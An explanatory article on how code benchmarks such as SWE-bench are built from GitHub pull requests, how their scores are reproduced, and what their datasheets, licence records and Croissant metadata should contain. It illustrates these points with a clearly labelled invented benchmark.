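# Datasheets, licences and reproducibility for machine-learning benchmarks built from public code

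## What a code benchmark contains and what it means to reproduce it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A code benchmark asks a system to write or change program code and usually grades the answer by running tests. Many code benchmarks take their tasks from public software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. The builders copy a project's files, a description of a problem in them, and the developers' fix.

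A benchmark built from public code is a dataset, so its users need to know where each item came from and what it is for. A datasheet, a structured document that accompanies the data, records this information. Most of the benchmark's content was written by other people, who hold the copyright. The benchmark is also software, so each task must still install and give the same verdict years after the original project has changed.

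The standard example is SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Claude 2, the best model in the paper's main comparison, solved 1.96% of them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports that by September 2025 the top entry on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators had checked, had reached 76.8%. OpenAI helped to make that subset but has since stopped evaluating models on it, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

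### One task taken apart

A short task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows the parts of a benchmark task. OpenAI presented it as an example of a good task in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

The task starts from a GitHub issue, a ticket where someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. Here, a user had passed the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the SymPy function `kernS` and got a Python error because the function tried to read a variable before giving it a value. The issue consists of a title, a few lines of code and the error message, and the system under test is given no other description of the problem. Most issues are longer, and the mean across SWE-bench is 195 words.

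Along with the issue, the system receives a repository snapshot, which is the full contents of the project at one commit (a saved state of the code with its own identifier). SWE-bench uses the base commit, the state to which the developers applied their fix. An average snapshot has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, so much of the work is finding the right place to make changes. The task record stores only the project's name and the commit's identifier, not the code. Project owners can rewrite or delete their history, so on the day Jimenez and colleagues collected a repository's tasks, they copied the whole repository to a mirror they control.

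The developers' fix came as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge. Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a reference patch, which contains all the other changes and proves that the task can be solved. The system sees neither patch. A typical reference patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, but a few very large ones raise the mean to 33 lines.

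The new test for the SymPy task is one line, which asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. It fails on the snapshot and passes with the reference patch applied, so SWE-bench lists it as a "fail-to-pass" test. The record also lists "pass-to-pass" tests from the same files, which pass both before and after the fix and catch patches that break existing behaviour. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. To solve a task, a system must pass all of its tests.

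The tests run in a container image, which is a packaged copy of an operating system, libraries and code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models, examined the image for a task from the web framework Django. The bottom layer is Ubuntu 22.04 with some general tools. Above it is an environment layer with Python 3.6 and the libraries Django needs, and on top is an instance layer with Django's code, reset to the base commit. Tasks close together in time need much the same libraries, so Django's 850 tasks share 12 environment layers. Two details in the build scripts could prevent someone from rebuilding the same image later. The scripts fetch the code from Django's own repository, so the mirrors give no protection at that step. They also set only a minimum version for some libraries, such as `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, so the installed version depends on the day of the build.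 Epoch AI therefore publishes finished images, which it built for 2,290 of the 2,294 tasks.

The last part is the harness, the software that runs the tasks and grades the results. For each task it opens the container, applies the test patch and then the system's patch, runs the test command and reads the log. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. If the system's patch will not apply, the harness tries once to repair its formatting, and the task scores zero if the patch still will not apply. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

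A pass therefore means that certain tests passed, and test results can understate or overstate how good a solution is. In one scikit-learn task, the issue is about a function that ignores one of its parameters. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers agreed on in a pull request discussion that the system never sees, so OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. Conversely, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many patches that pass.

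### How pull requests become tasks

Jimenez and colleagues built the SWE-bench tasks from existing pull requests rather than writing them by hand. They started with the most downloaded packages on PyPI, the index where Python programmers publish their libraries, found the repository behind each, and checked that its licence allowed free use. This left 12 projects, from which they downloaded all 93,139 pull requests.

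A first filter used only the records. It kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, its text or commit messages linked it to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it changed a test file. That left 11,407 candidates.

For the second filter, the builders installed each candidate's project at its base commit, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the reference patch. About half of the candidates dropped out because one of these steps failed. The builders then used the logs to discard any task in which no test went from fail to pass, since its tests could not show whether a fix worked. They also discarded tasks whose pre-patch log showed an import or attribute error, a sign that the tests call a function first named in the fix, whose name no outsider could guess. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

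The yield varied widely between projects. Django supplied 850 tasks, 37% of the benchmark, while Flask, a smaller web framework, supplied 11 from 2,434 pull requests. The filters also favour small, isolated bug fixes because, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, merged changes with their own tests tend to be of this kind. Annotators estimated that about 90% of the tasks in Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. However, the procedure needs little manual work, and anyone can rerun it on newer pull requests, which is one defence against contamination, the presence of tasks or their solutions in a model's training data.

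### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a score

Scientists use "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" loosely, and sometimes in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines all three in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result using the original authors' artifacts, that is, their code, data and scripts. Replicability means that an independent group gets the same result using artifacts it developed entirely on its own. Until 2020 the ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. According to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it did not update documents that already had a badge, so older papers may use the terms in the opposite sense.

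The definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) are close to the ACM's current ones. Reproduction uses the same data, code, methods and conditions, and one can often expect the results to agree almost to the last bit. Replication addresses the same scientific question with newly collected data, and the outcome may be a degree of agreement rather than a plain yes or no.

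How closely a recomputed benchmark score should match the original depends on which part is recomputed. Producing a score takes two steps. The AI system writes a patch for each task, and then the harness grades the patches. A second group that regrades stored patches in the same container images should get the same verdict on nearly every task. Verdicts may differ because of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, or because the environment is loosely specified. The first SWE-bench harness set up its environments with conda, a tool that installs Python and its libraries in separate folders. Results differed between computers, and the builders concluded that conda left the setup "underspecified" and moved to containers. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) reports that in the new harness the reference patch, which is the developers' own fix,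 passed consistently on 2,289 of 2,294 tasks.

Rerunning the AI system adds more variation, because language models normally draw their output at random and can write a different patch each time. Harbor, a framework for running AI agents on benchmarks, provides an example of the size. Its developers re-implemented the SWE-bench Verified harness and compared scores. Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an official run of one agent with GPT-5 mini solved 56.3% of tasks, while three runs in Harbor averaged 54.5%, with a reported spread of 0.7 points. Over 499 tasks, the gap is about nine tasks. With a different agent and model, an earlier version of the re-implementation and the original harness both scored 53.11%. Harbor kept the original tasks but replaced the harness, so neither of the ACM's terms fits this exercise well, and it is more useful to know what changed than which term applies.

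Differences in setup can be far larger than that. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI reported GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI found that leaving out its 16 tasks would move GPT-5 mini's score by only a tenth of a point, but could shift a score by 3.2 points in the worst case. The scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps, matters much more. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with their tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with another scaffold. In February 2026 Epoch AI changed its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It gave the result a new version number and tested key models again. To reproduce a score, another group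 needs the model's name, the scaffold, the task list, the images and the limits.

To replicate a benchmark result, a second group would mine new tasks by the same procedure and test the systems on them, but it should not expect the same percentage. GPT-4o with one scaffold solved 16% of the full SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, even though Verified is a sample of the same tasks, drawn after annotators removed the flawed ones. A replication can more reasonably confirm that one system solves more tasks than another, or that there is a large gap between two generations of models.

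### Licences, and an invented benchmark

Other groups can reproduce a score only if they can lawfully obtain the code. Copyright protects code from the moment someone writes it, even if it is later put on a public website. A licence is the rights holders' standing permission to use the code under certain conditions. If a project has no licence, outsiders may copy, change or redistribute it only as far as a legal exception or the website's terms allow.

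Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache-2.0 allow nearly any reuse, including commercial use, as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notice. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also allow commercial use, but anyone who distributes a work derived from the code must put that work under the same licence. This condition can apply to distributing copies of GPL code, but not to running it privately. A benchmark such as SWE-bench distributes copies of code in its task records (patches and tests), container images (whole snapshots) and mirrors (complete project histories).

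Jimenez and colleagues list a licence for each of their 12 repositories and note that all of them permit non-commercial use if users respect the original terms. This is true but incomplete, because the permissive licences also allow commercial use and the GPL imposes more conditions than they do. *SWE-rebench V2*, a later dataset of the same type, records a licence and a container image name for every task. The original SWE-bench record has no field for either.

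The later steps use numbers from an invented benchmark of 300 tasks drawn from 12 public repositories. It is unrelated to SWE-bench Lite, a real subset of SWE-bench that also has 300 tasks. The table compares the invented benchmark with SWE-bench. The SWE-bench figures are the task counts that Jimenez and colleagues report for each repository, added up by licence.

| Licence of the repository | SWE-bench: repositories (tasks) | Invented benchmark: repositories (tasks) |
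|---|---|---|
| MIT, BSD or Apache-2.0 | 8 (1,480) | 8 (210) |
| GPL | 1 (57) | 2 (45) |
| Custom | 3 (757) | 1 (25) |
| None | 0 | 1 (20) |
| Total | 12 (2,294) | 12 (300) |

A third of SWE-bench comes from repositories whose licence the builders labelled only "Custom", so someone has to read the licence text to learn what it permits. The invented benchmark has fewer such tasks, but its 20 tasks from the repository without a licence are a harder case. Suppose a system solves 150 of the 300 tasks, a score of 50%, including 14 of those 20. If the builders cannot get permission and withdraw the 20 tasks, the same patches score 136 out of 280, or 48.6%. Nobody can then reproduce the published 50% from the public release, although neither the model nor the harness has changed.

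## What the datasheet of a benchmark should say

Someone who finds both 50% and 48.6% reported for the same system on the invented benchmark needs to know that its builders withdrew 20 tasks, and why. The usual place for this information is a datasheet. The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for machine-learning datasets, so that the people who make a dataset would think about their choices while they could still change them, and the people who use it would know enough to choose a suitable one.

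### The original questions

Gebru and colleagues list about 60 questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. The questions are general enough to fit photographs or medical records, so the right-hand column of the table adapts them to a code benchmark.

| Group | Typical questions | What they mean for a code benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, why, and with whose money? | Which coding skill the builders wanted to test, and whether a company that sells coding models paid for the work |
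| Composition | What is one item, and how many are there? Does the dataset depend on outside resources? | Number of tasks and repositories, and whether the release includes the code or users must fetch it from GitHub |
| Collection | How and when did the makers gather the data, and how did they sample it? | Rules for choosing repositories and pull requests, with dates |
| Processing | What did the makers clean, label or remove, and did they keep the raw data? | Discarded tasks, rewritten issues, edited tests |
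| Uses | What is the dataset suitable for, and what not? | Comparing systems, as opposed to training them |
| Distribution | Under which licence does it come, and do third parties impose restrictions? | The terms of every source repository |
| Maintenance | Who hosts it, who answers questions, and what happens to old versions? | Corrected tasks and requests for removal |

Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on two existing datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, and gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the later version spreads these across the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. Factual questions suit code benchmarks well because a builder can record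 with certainty that a project had a GPL-2.0 licence file at a given commit, whereas most builders cannot judge whether their release complies with the GPL.

A code benchmark needs provenance for every task, so its datasheet has to be a summary that points to a longer record with one entry per task. Gebru and colleagues did not design datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove that a dataset measures what its makers intend.

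### What a score means

A builder could answer all of these questions and still not explain how the benchmark turns a system's output into a score. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with its metrics and the processing steps around them, and offers a template for documenting all of it. The template has 30 fields in six groups. Some fields, such as the source and size of the data, repeat the datasheet questions. The main addition is a group on methodology, which covers the methods, metrics, exact calculation, interpretation of scores, baseline results and validation. Other fields cover limitations, similar benchmarks and out-of-scope uses.

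The interpretation field prevents simple mistakes in reading scores. One of the two example cards describes BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, which produces an accuracy figure, where higher is better, and a bias score, where higher is worse. In a code benchmark, a higher score is obviously better, but readers still need to know what a solved task means. For SWE-bench, the calculation field would contain the rule that every listed test must pass, and the interpretation field would contain METR's finding that maintainers would reject some patches that pass. The validation field for SWE-bench Verified could mention that OpenAI engaged 93 professional developers to check the tests and issue descriptions, according to *UTBoost* (2025).

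*Data Cards* presents a related format, a structured summary of 31 aspects of a dataset for readers of varied expertise. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed it at Google while writing 22 cards with 12 teams. It too describes datasets and not scoring.

In the first of two studies of their template, Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, draft cards for 100 benchmarks from the published papers. In the second, they interviewed ten people who had evaluated models themselves (six PhD students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical-sales engineer), with five years' experience on average. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, the participants described how they look for benchmarks, read one example card and commented on it. A strong majority said such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. More than half independently asked for sample data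 and a direct comparison with similar benchmarks, which the card lacked.

In the other study, Sokol and colleagues emailed the benchmarks' authors and asked them to check the draft cards. Of the 25 who responded, 10 found the card correct or wanted only minor clarifications. Common requests were to correct dataset sizes and repository links and to make loose descriptions of the method more precise. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the authors largely confirmed the cards' accuracy, which overstates a result of 10 out of 25.

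The interviews are good evidence of what ten mostly academic users want to see, but weaker evidence that cards improve decisions. The interviewer introduced herself as a researcher on the project, which encourages polite answers, and the study did not compare people with and without a card. The request for sample data is the most useful result for a code benchmark, since one complete task, like the SymPy example, explains more than a page of description.

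### Who should fill it in

Gebru and colleagues oppose automatic datasheets because makers who don't write the answers themselves lose an occasion to reflect. Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, reply in effect that handwritten cards take so much work that few people will produce them. Their tool collects a benchmark's paper and its entries in public catalogues, and a language model writes the card from them. The tool then splits the card into single statements and scores each from 0 to 1 for how well the collected material supports it. A model or a person revises the low-scoring statements.

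This check catches false statements but not omissions, as Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions on Portuguese, and a card that lists only Portuguese passes. Similarly, a card that gave the invented benchmark's licence as "MIT" could pass, since some of its repositories do use MIT. It seems sensible for software to fill in what it can read from the files, such as commits, task counts and lists of tests, and for the builders to write the entries on uses, interpretation and defects.

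*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) builds on these generated cards in a public site that covers 635 benchmarks. Its plain-language view gives three notes on each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat and whom or what it is intended for. These notes make a good opening for a datasheet, because many readers will read no further. The median benchmark on the site has only 10.7% of the documentation fields filled, and just 211 of the 635 have a matching card.

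### Source repository and commit

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that builders tend to document a dataset's uses best and its collection and processing worst. For a code benchmark, "issues from popular Python projects on GitHub" is a weak description of collection. Adding the project names or a branch such as `main`, whose contents change with every merge, helps little.

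For each task, a good datasheet gives the repository's address, the full 40-character identifier of the base commit, the pull request number, and the dates when the developers merged the fix and the benchmark's builders collected it. Most of this fits in ordinary columns. For example, *SWE rebench V2 PRs*, a companion set to SWE-rebench V2, has columns for the repository, base commit, pull request number and creation date. This information lets readers fetch exactly the same files, check whether two benchmarks share a task, and compare a task's date with a model's training cutoff.

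The record works even if the benchmark distributes no code. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can resolve issues with machine-checked proofs, names each project and commit and leaves readers to get the snapshot themselves. However, the project's owners may delete the commit. Gebru and colleagues ask whether outside resources will stay available and whether an archived copy exists. The datasheet should answer by giving the location of a mirror or stating that there is no archived copy.

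### Licence per repository and per file

Benchmarks often give weak answers about licences, even when they publish a careful table. *SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark of software security tasks, infers that its use of its repositories complies with their licences because most of those licences are permissive. That reasoning does not cover the rest, and the same table lists the compression tool UPX under GPL-2.0 and two libraries under the LGPL, a weaker form of copyleft. *DDBench* (2026), on debugging distributed systems, calls the licence terms of all 13 of its projects permissive. But two of the projects, Dragonfly and Consul, use the Business Source License, which restricts production use for a period, and another uses MPL-2.0, a copyleft licence that applies file by file. Both licences allow copying, so the release may well be lawful, but a company that relied on the word "permissive" and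 put the code into a product could breach their terms.

The datasheet should have one row per repository, giving the licence's SPDX identifier (a standard short name such as `MIT` or `GPL-3.0-only`) where one exists. Where none exists, the row should describe the licence, as *SWE-Proof* does for the plotting library Matplotlib, whose licence derives from that of the Python Software Foundation. *SWE-Proof* also lists ten of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified under standard permissive licences. The original SWE-bench list did so for only eight, so two of its three "Custom" entries were ordinary permissive licences.

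A repository's main licence does not always cover every file. *CrossSWE* (2026), whose tasks each span several repositories, reviewed the licences of all 165 of its sources. Some tasks involve commercially licensed parts of MUI X, a collection of interface components, so the builders had to check in the vendor's documentation that non-production use in a benchmark is permitted. A good entry therefore lists each file in a task's patches or snapshot whose licence differs from the repository's. Finding these files is part of the tracing work, which needs its own tools.

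The datasheet should say where the builders could not establish a licence. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for completing hardware code, answered "No" on a conference checklist that asks whether the paper credits its sources and respects their licences, and explained that its inventory keeps the notices the builders found and marks unresolved cases. This is more useful than an unsupported "yes" because readers can leave out the unresolved cases. With a per-repository table and a list of exceptions, a company that does not want to redistribute copyleft code can work out which tasks remain.

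IBM's *BenchmarkMetadataCard*, a machine-readable version of the BenchmarkCards template, allows any number of data sources but at most one licence. For a benchmark built from many repositories, the licence field should give only the licence for the builders' own work, and the card should link to the full table of licences.

### Notices carried

A datasheet should reproduce each repository's licence notice as well as name the licence. Nebius, which publishes *SWE rebench V2 PRs*, releases the dataset under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, asks users to respect each repository's own licence, and names that licence for every task as it stood at the commit. Recording the licence at the commit is right, because projects sometimes change their licences. However, the name "MIT" omits the copyright line that the MIT licence requires copies to keep.

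A good datasheet names a folder in the release that contains the licence text, copyright lines and any attribution file from each repository at the recorded commit, and states that every container image includes the same folder. Someone who republishes part of the benchmark can then copy the right notices along with the code.

The entry should also distinguish the builders' own work from third-party material. *Messier* (2026), a corpus assembled from other benchmarks, has wording that others could adapt. Its MIT licence covers only its original contributions, such as conversion code and summary tables, and each third-party part stays under its original terms. *EvoCodeBench* (2024) gives a single Creative Commons licence for the whole benchmark, so a reader cannot tell what terms apply to the code inside.

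### Changes to issue text and tests

Benchmark builders often edit the original issue because it is too vague. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, had experts rewrite under-specified issues for its benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Such edits can make a task fair but can also give away the solution. In the scikit-learn task that OpenAI judged nearly impossible, adding the exact wording of the warning would make the task solvable, but the system would no longer have to work out that a warning was needed.

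If issue descriptions were rewritten, the datasheet should mark each rewritten task, keep the original text next to the new one, and record who or which model made the change and what information it added. A statement such as "We cleaned the issue descriptions" is not enough. *SWE rebench V2 PRs* does part of this by storing the pull request's description in a separate column from the problem statement. A reader with both texts can check whether the rewriting gives hints, or run a system on both versions and measure the difference.

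The datasheet should also state whether the builders deleted, loosened or added tests, since "We use the developers' tests" leaves this unclear. It should count the tasks with edited tests, and each task record should hold the original test patch, the edited version and the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The datasheet should also identify the program that reads the test log, because a mistake there can change the verdict even when the patch and the tests are the same. *UTBoost* points out that the SWE-bench harness extracts results with hand-written text patterns, averaging 23 lines of code per repository. With these records, a reader can grade a stored patch again and trace a surprising failure to the patch, the tests or the program that reads the log.

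Readers also need to know which of these parts they can get. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for coding agents, includes a table listing the release status of each component, including prompts, images, harness, grading tests and reference solutions. Every entry is "Released", but such a table is most useful for benchmarks that release only some of their components.

### Environment

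A link to a page of Docker images is a weak way to identify a benchmark's environment, because the publisher can replace an image without changing its name. According to *SWE-Proof*, the images for SWE-bench Verified are tagged `latest`, while each SWE-Bench Pro task record specifies a fixed tag. A fixed tag is better, though the publisher can still point it to a different image. The safest entry is the image's digest, a long number computed from its contents, which changes whenever the image does. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark of performance improvements, adds a useful column for the commit that determines the project's dependencies, so that a reader can also try to rebuild the environment.

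The entry should include the processor type and anything the image lacks. *GameEngineBench* (2026), whose 110 tasks use the Unreal game engine, does this well. It warns that 19 tasks need a plugin copied from the user's own Unreal installation and that its builders did not verify the starting states of these tasks end to end. With a good description, a group can run the tasks in the same software the builders used and know beforehand which results to treat with caution.

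### Splits and uses

A datasheet should give the number of tasks in each split, the rule that assigned them, whether any repository appears in more than one split, and who can run the hidden part. Readers need these details to interpret a score, and a statement that a held-out set exists to prevent contamination does not supply them. SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, has a public set, a held-out set and a private set of proprietary code from startup companies. If its documentation makes clear which set a score refers to, readers can tell whether an outside group could repeat the run.

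*Long Code Arena* (2024), a group of benchmarks for models that read long stretches of code, includes a full datasheet in the style of Gebru and colleagues. The datasheet says that, to the best of its makers' knowledge, there are no tasks for which the dataset should not be used. It should almost certainly have ruled out training, because a model's score on tasks it was trained on is meaningless. The datasheet gives more practical guidance when it says that GitHub's rules oblige researchers to publish resulting papers as open access.

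A good entry on uses states which comparison the benchmark supports and which claims it does not. For a benchmark of small Python bug fixes, it would rule out training on the tasks, drawing conclusions about other programming languages, and treating the score as the share of a programmer's work that a system can do. A buyer who sees such a claim in an advertisement can then check it against the benchmark's documentation.

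### Known defects

A datasheet should list the benchmark's known defects, since every large set has some. Leaving the field empty is the weakest answer, and "we checked all tasks carefully" is little better. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (2025) examined LocBench, an earlier set of 560 tasks, and found 10 that duplicated another task or had a pull request that did not match the issue. Removing them would change a score of 50% by at most 0.9 points in either direction, which can reorder two systems that are close together on a leaderboard.

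For each task with a known problem, the datasheet should list the task's identifier, the problem, the date it was discovered and whether the task still counts towards the score. Readers can then recompute a score without those tasks, and a group that sees odd results can check whether others have met the same problem. The list should also include known gaps in the builders' checks, as *GameEngineBench* does with its 19 tasks.

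### Contact and removal

*EvoCodeBench* accepts responsibility for any violation of rights and promises appropriate action where needed, such as removing data. This is a decent commitment but a weak datasheet entry, because it doesn't give developers who find their code in the benchmark a contact address, a deadline or a description of what would be removed. Removal can involve the task record, the container image, the mirror of the repository and copies on other websites.

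A good datasheet explains how developers can ask for their code to be removed. It gives a contact address that somebody reads, the information a request should contain, a time limit for the reply and a list of the places from which the builders will delete the material. After a removal, builders can do what *Messier* does for sources with unclear terms and publish only identifiers or pass and fail results, if even that is permitted. The datasheet should also explain how removal affects scores, so that users of the benchmark can see why the task count fell.

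### An excerpt for the invented benchmark

The excerpt below describes version 1.0 of the invented benchmark. Everything in it is invented, including the results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether an AI system can fix a reported bug in an existing Python project so that the listed tests pass |
| Main caveat | A patch that passes may still be one that maintainers would reject |
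| Intended for | Comparing systems under the same scaffold and limits |
| Size | We collected 300 tasks from 12 repositories, dropped 20 and kept 280 from 11 repositories |
| Dropped tasks | All 20 came from one repository without a licence, whose owners had not answered our request for permission. We publish the task identifiers, but no code, issue text or tests |
| Source | Each task record gives the repository, full base commit, pull request number, merge date and collection date. We keep a mirror of all 11 repositories |
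| Licences | MIT, BSD or Apache-2.0: 210 tasks, 8 repositories. GPL: 45 tasks, 2 repositories. Custom: 25 tasks, 1 repository. Task records name any file under a different licence |
| Notices | The folder `notices` holds the licence text and copyright lines of each repository at the recorded commits. Every image contains a copy |
| Issue text | Original in 252 tasks. In 28 we added a name or message that the tests require; the record holds both versions |
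| Tests | The developers' own in 271 tasks. In 9 we removed a check on exact wording; the record holds both versions |
| Environment | One image per task, identified by digest, for x86-64 processors. Tests run without internet access |
| Splits | 200 public tasks and 80 held out. The held-out tasks are the 80 with the latest merge dates. Only we can run them |
| Scoring | A task counts as solved if all its listed tests pass. Report the two splits separately. One task is worth 0.5 points on the public split and 1.25 on the held-out split |
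| Baseline | One system solved 102 public tasks (51.0%) and 34 held-out tasks (42.5%), or 136 of 280 overall (48.6%) |
| Do not use for | Training or tuning a model that you will later test here; claims about other languages or about whole programming jobs |
| Known defects | Three public tasks each have one flaky test. They still count in version 1.0, and the defects file gives their identifiers |
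| Contact and removal | Write to the address in the release with the repository and commit. We reply within 14 days. On removal we delete the record, image and mirror, keep the identifier and issue a new version |

From this excerpt, a company that avoids copyleft code can count 235 tasks outside the GPL repositories, though it would need to read the custom licence that covers 25 of them. Outsiders have to take the entry on the held-out split on trust, because they can check neither the 80 tasks nor the 42.5%.

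## Machine-readable metadata, publication rules and the state of documentation

The excerpt above helps a person who has already found the benchmark. Searching thousands of datasets for those without GPL code, or loading one with a few lines of code, requires the same facts in a form that software can read. The usual format is Croissant. A Croissant record is a file in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data, that accompanies a dataset and describes it under standard field names. *Croissant* (2024) introduced the format, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, published the current version, 1.1, as the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026).

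### The four layers of a Croissant record

The top layer describes the dataset as a whole, with its name, creator, publication date, version and licence. The resource layer lists the files, each with an address, a format and preferably a checksum, which identifies a file's exact contents as a digest does for an image. The structure layer describes how to read the files, for instance that each row of a table is one task and that one column holds the base commit. The semantic layer explains what the values mean for machine learning. For example, it can mark records as a test split so users can load only those.

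The `license` field in the top layer is compulsory. It can hold several values, and MLCommons recommends giving each as a link to a standard licence on the SPDX list. An optional field gives the licence of the metadata record, which can differ from that of the data. These fields work well for a dataset with one owner, but the builders of a code benchmark also need a licence column in the structure layer, because the top-layer list does not show which licence covers each task.

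The responsible AI (RAI) fields extend the core format. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format* (2024) proposed them because existing documentation overlapped, had no common structure and relied on prose that software could not easily process. According to MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification*, its editors reviewed existing documentation tools and added the properties that the core format lacked. The fields on social impact, biases and limitations, for example, come from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Other fields cover how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, count 20 such fields and point out that they rely on text descriptions. Software can therefore find the entry on limitations but cannot easily interpret it.

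Version 1.1 added standard vocabularies for provenance and conditions of use. A record can now include a file's source, the process that produced it and who ran that process. It can also include usage rules, and MLCommons (2026) expects software agents to check automatically whether a proposed use is permitted. However, the specification leaves the interpretation of outside vocabularies to whoever reads the file, so a rule against training on the benchmark has no effect on users whose software ignores it.

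MLCommons reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata. The large hosting sites generate these records automatically and fill in only the core fields, so the number is a poor measure of how well builders document their data.

### A record for the invented benchmark

This shortened record describes the public split of the invented benchmark. It leaves out the opening block of definitions and uses short names where a real file would have web addresses. The prefix `sc` marks terms from schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines, and `cr` marks Croissant's own terms.

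```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "conformsTo": "croissant/1.1",
  "name": "invented-benchmark",
  "description": "200 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects",
  "url": "dataset-home-page",
  "creator": { "@type": "sc:Organization", "name": "Invented Group" },
  "datePublished": "2026-12-01",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "license": [
    "CC-BY-4.0", "MIT", "BSD-3-Clause", "Apache-2.0", "GPL-3.0-only",
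    { "@type": "sc:CreativeWork", "name": "Custom, see notices folder" }
  ],
  "distribution": [ {
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "tasks.csv",
    "contentUrl": "data/tasks.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv",
    "sha256": "4be1 (shortened)"
  } ],
  "recordSet": [ {
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "tasks",
    "field": [
      { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "tasks/base_commit",
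        "dataType": "sc:Text",
        "source": { "fileObject": { "@id": "tasks.csv" },
                    "extract": { "column": "base_commit" } } },
      { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "tasks/licence",
        "dataType": "sc:Text",
        "source": { "fileObject": { "@id": "tasks.csv" },
                    "extract": { "column": "licence" } } }
    ]
  } ],
  "rai:dataLimitations": "A patch that passes may still be one that maintainers would reject.",
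  "rai:hasSyntheticData": false
}
```

The first licence, CC-BY-4.0, covers the builders' own work, and the others come from the source repositories. The list shows that the benchmark contains GPL code, and the `tasks/licence` column shows where. If the builders had entered only CC-BY-4.0, the record would still be valid, but a company that filtered a catalogue by licence would wrongly conclude that the benchmark contained no copyleft code. A full record would declare the remaining columns, such as the image digest, in the same way as the two shown.

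### What NeurIPS requires

The strongest push for such records comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. In 2025 the organisers made Croissant files mandatory and required authors to put their data in a lasting public repository. In its review of that year, NeurIPS reports that 11.9% of initial submissions lacked licence information, although the field was compulsory. Authors who named a licence mostly chose Creative Commons terms. Few submissions used the responsible-AI fields, which were still optional.

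For 2026 the organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and made a minimal set of those fields mandatory (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The table lists all eight fields, with possible entries for the invented benchmark.

| Field | What authors must describe | Entry for the invented benchmark |
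|---|---|---|
| `rai:dataLimitations` | Gaps, quality problems and unsuitable uses | Passing patches may be unmergeable; not for training |
| `rai:dataBiases` | Known or suspected biases, such as selection bias | Favours small bug fixes that came with tests |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Personal or sensitive information in the data | Developers' names in copyright lines, user names in some issues |
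| `rai:dataUseCases` | What the data measure, with evidence, and for which uses | Comparing systems under the same scaffold and limits |
| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Possible benefits, harms and safeguards | Buyers may mistake the score for a share of programming work |
| `rai:hasSyntheticData` | Whether any data are synthetic | No |
| `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | Source datasets | The source repositories |
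| `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | Collection, cleaning and annotation, and who did them | Filters, dates, edits to issues and tests |

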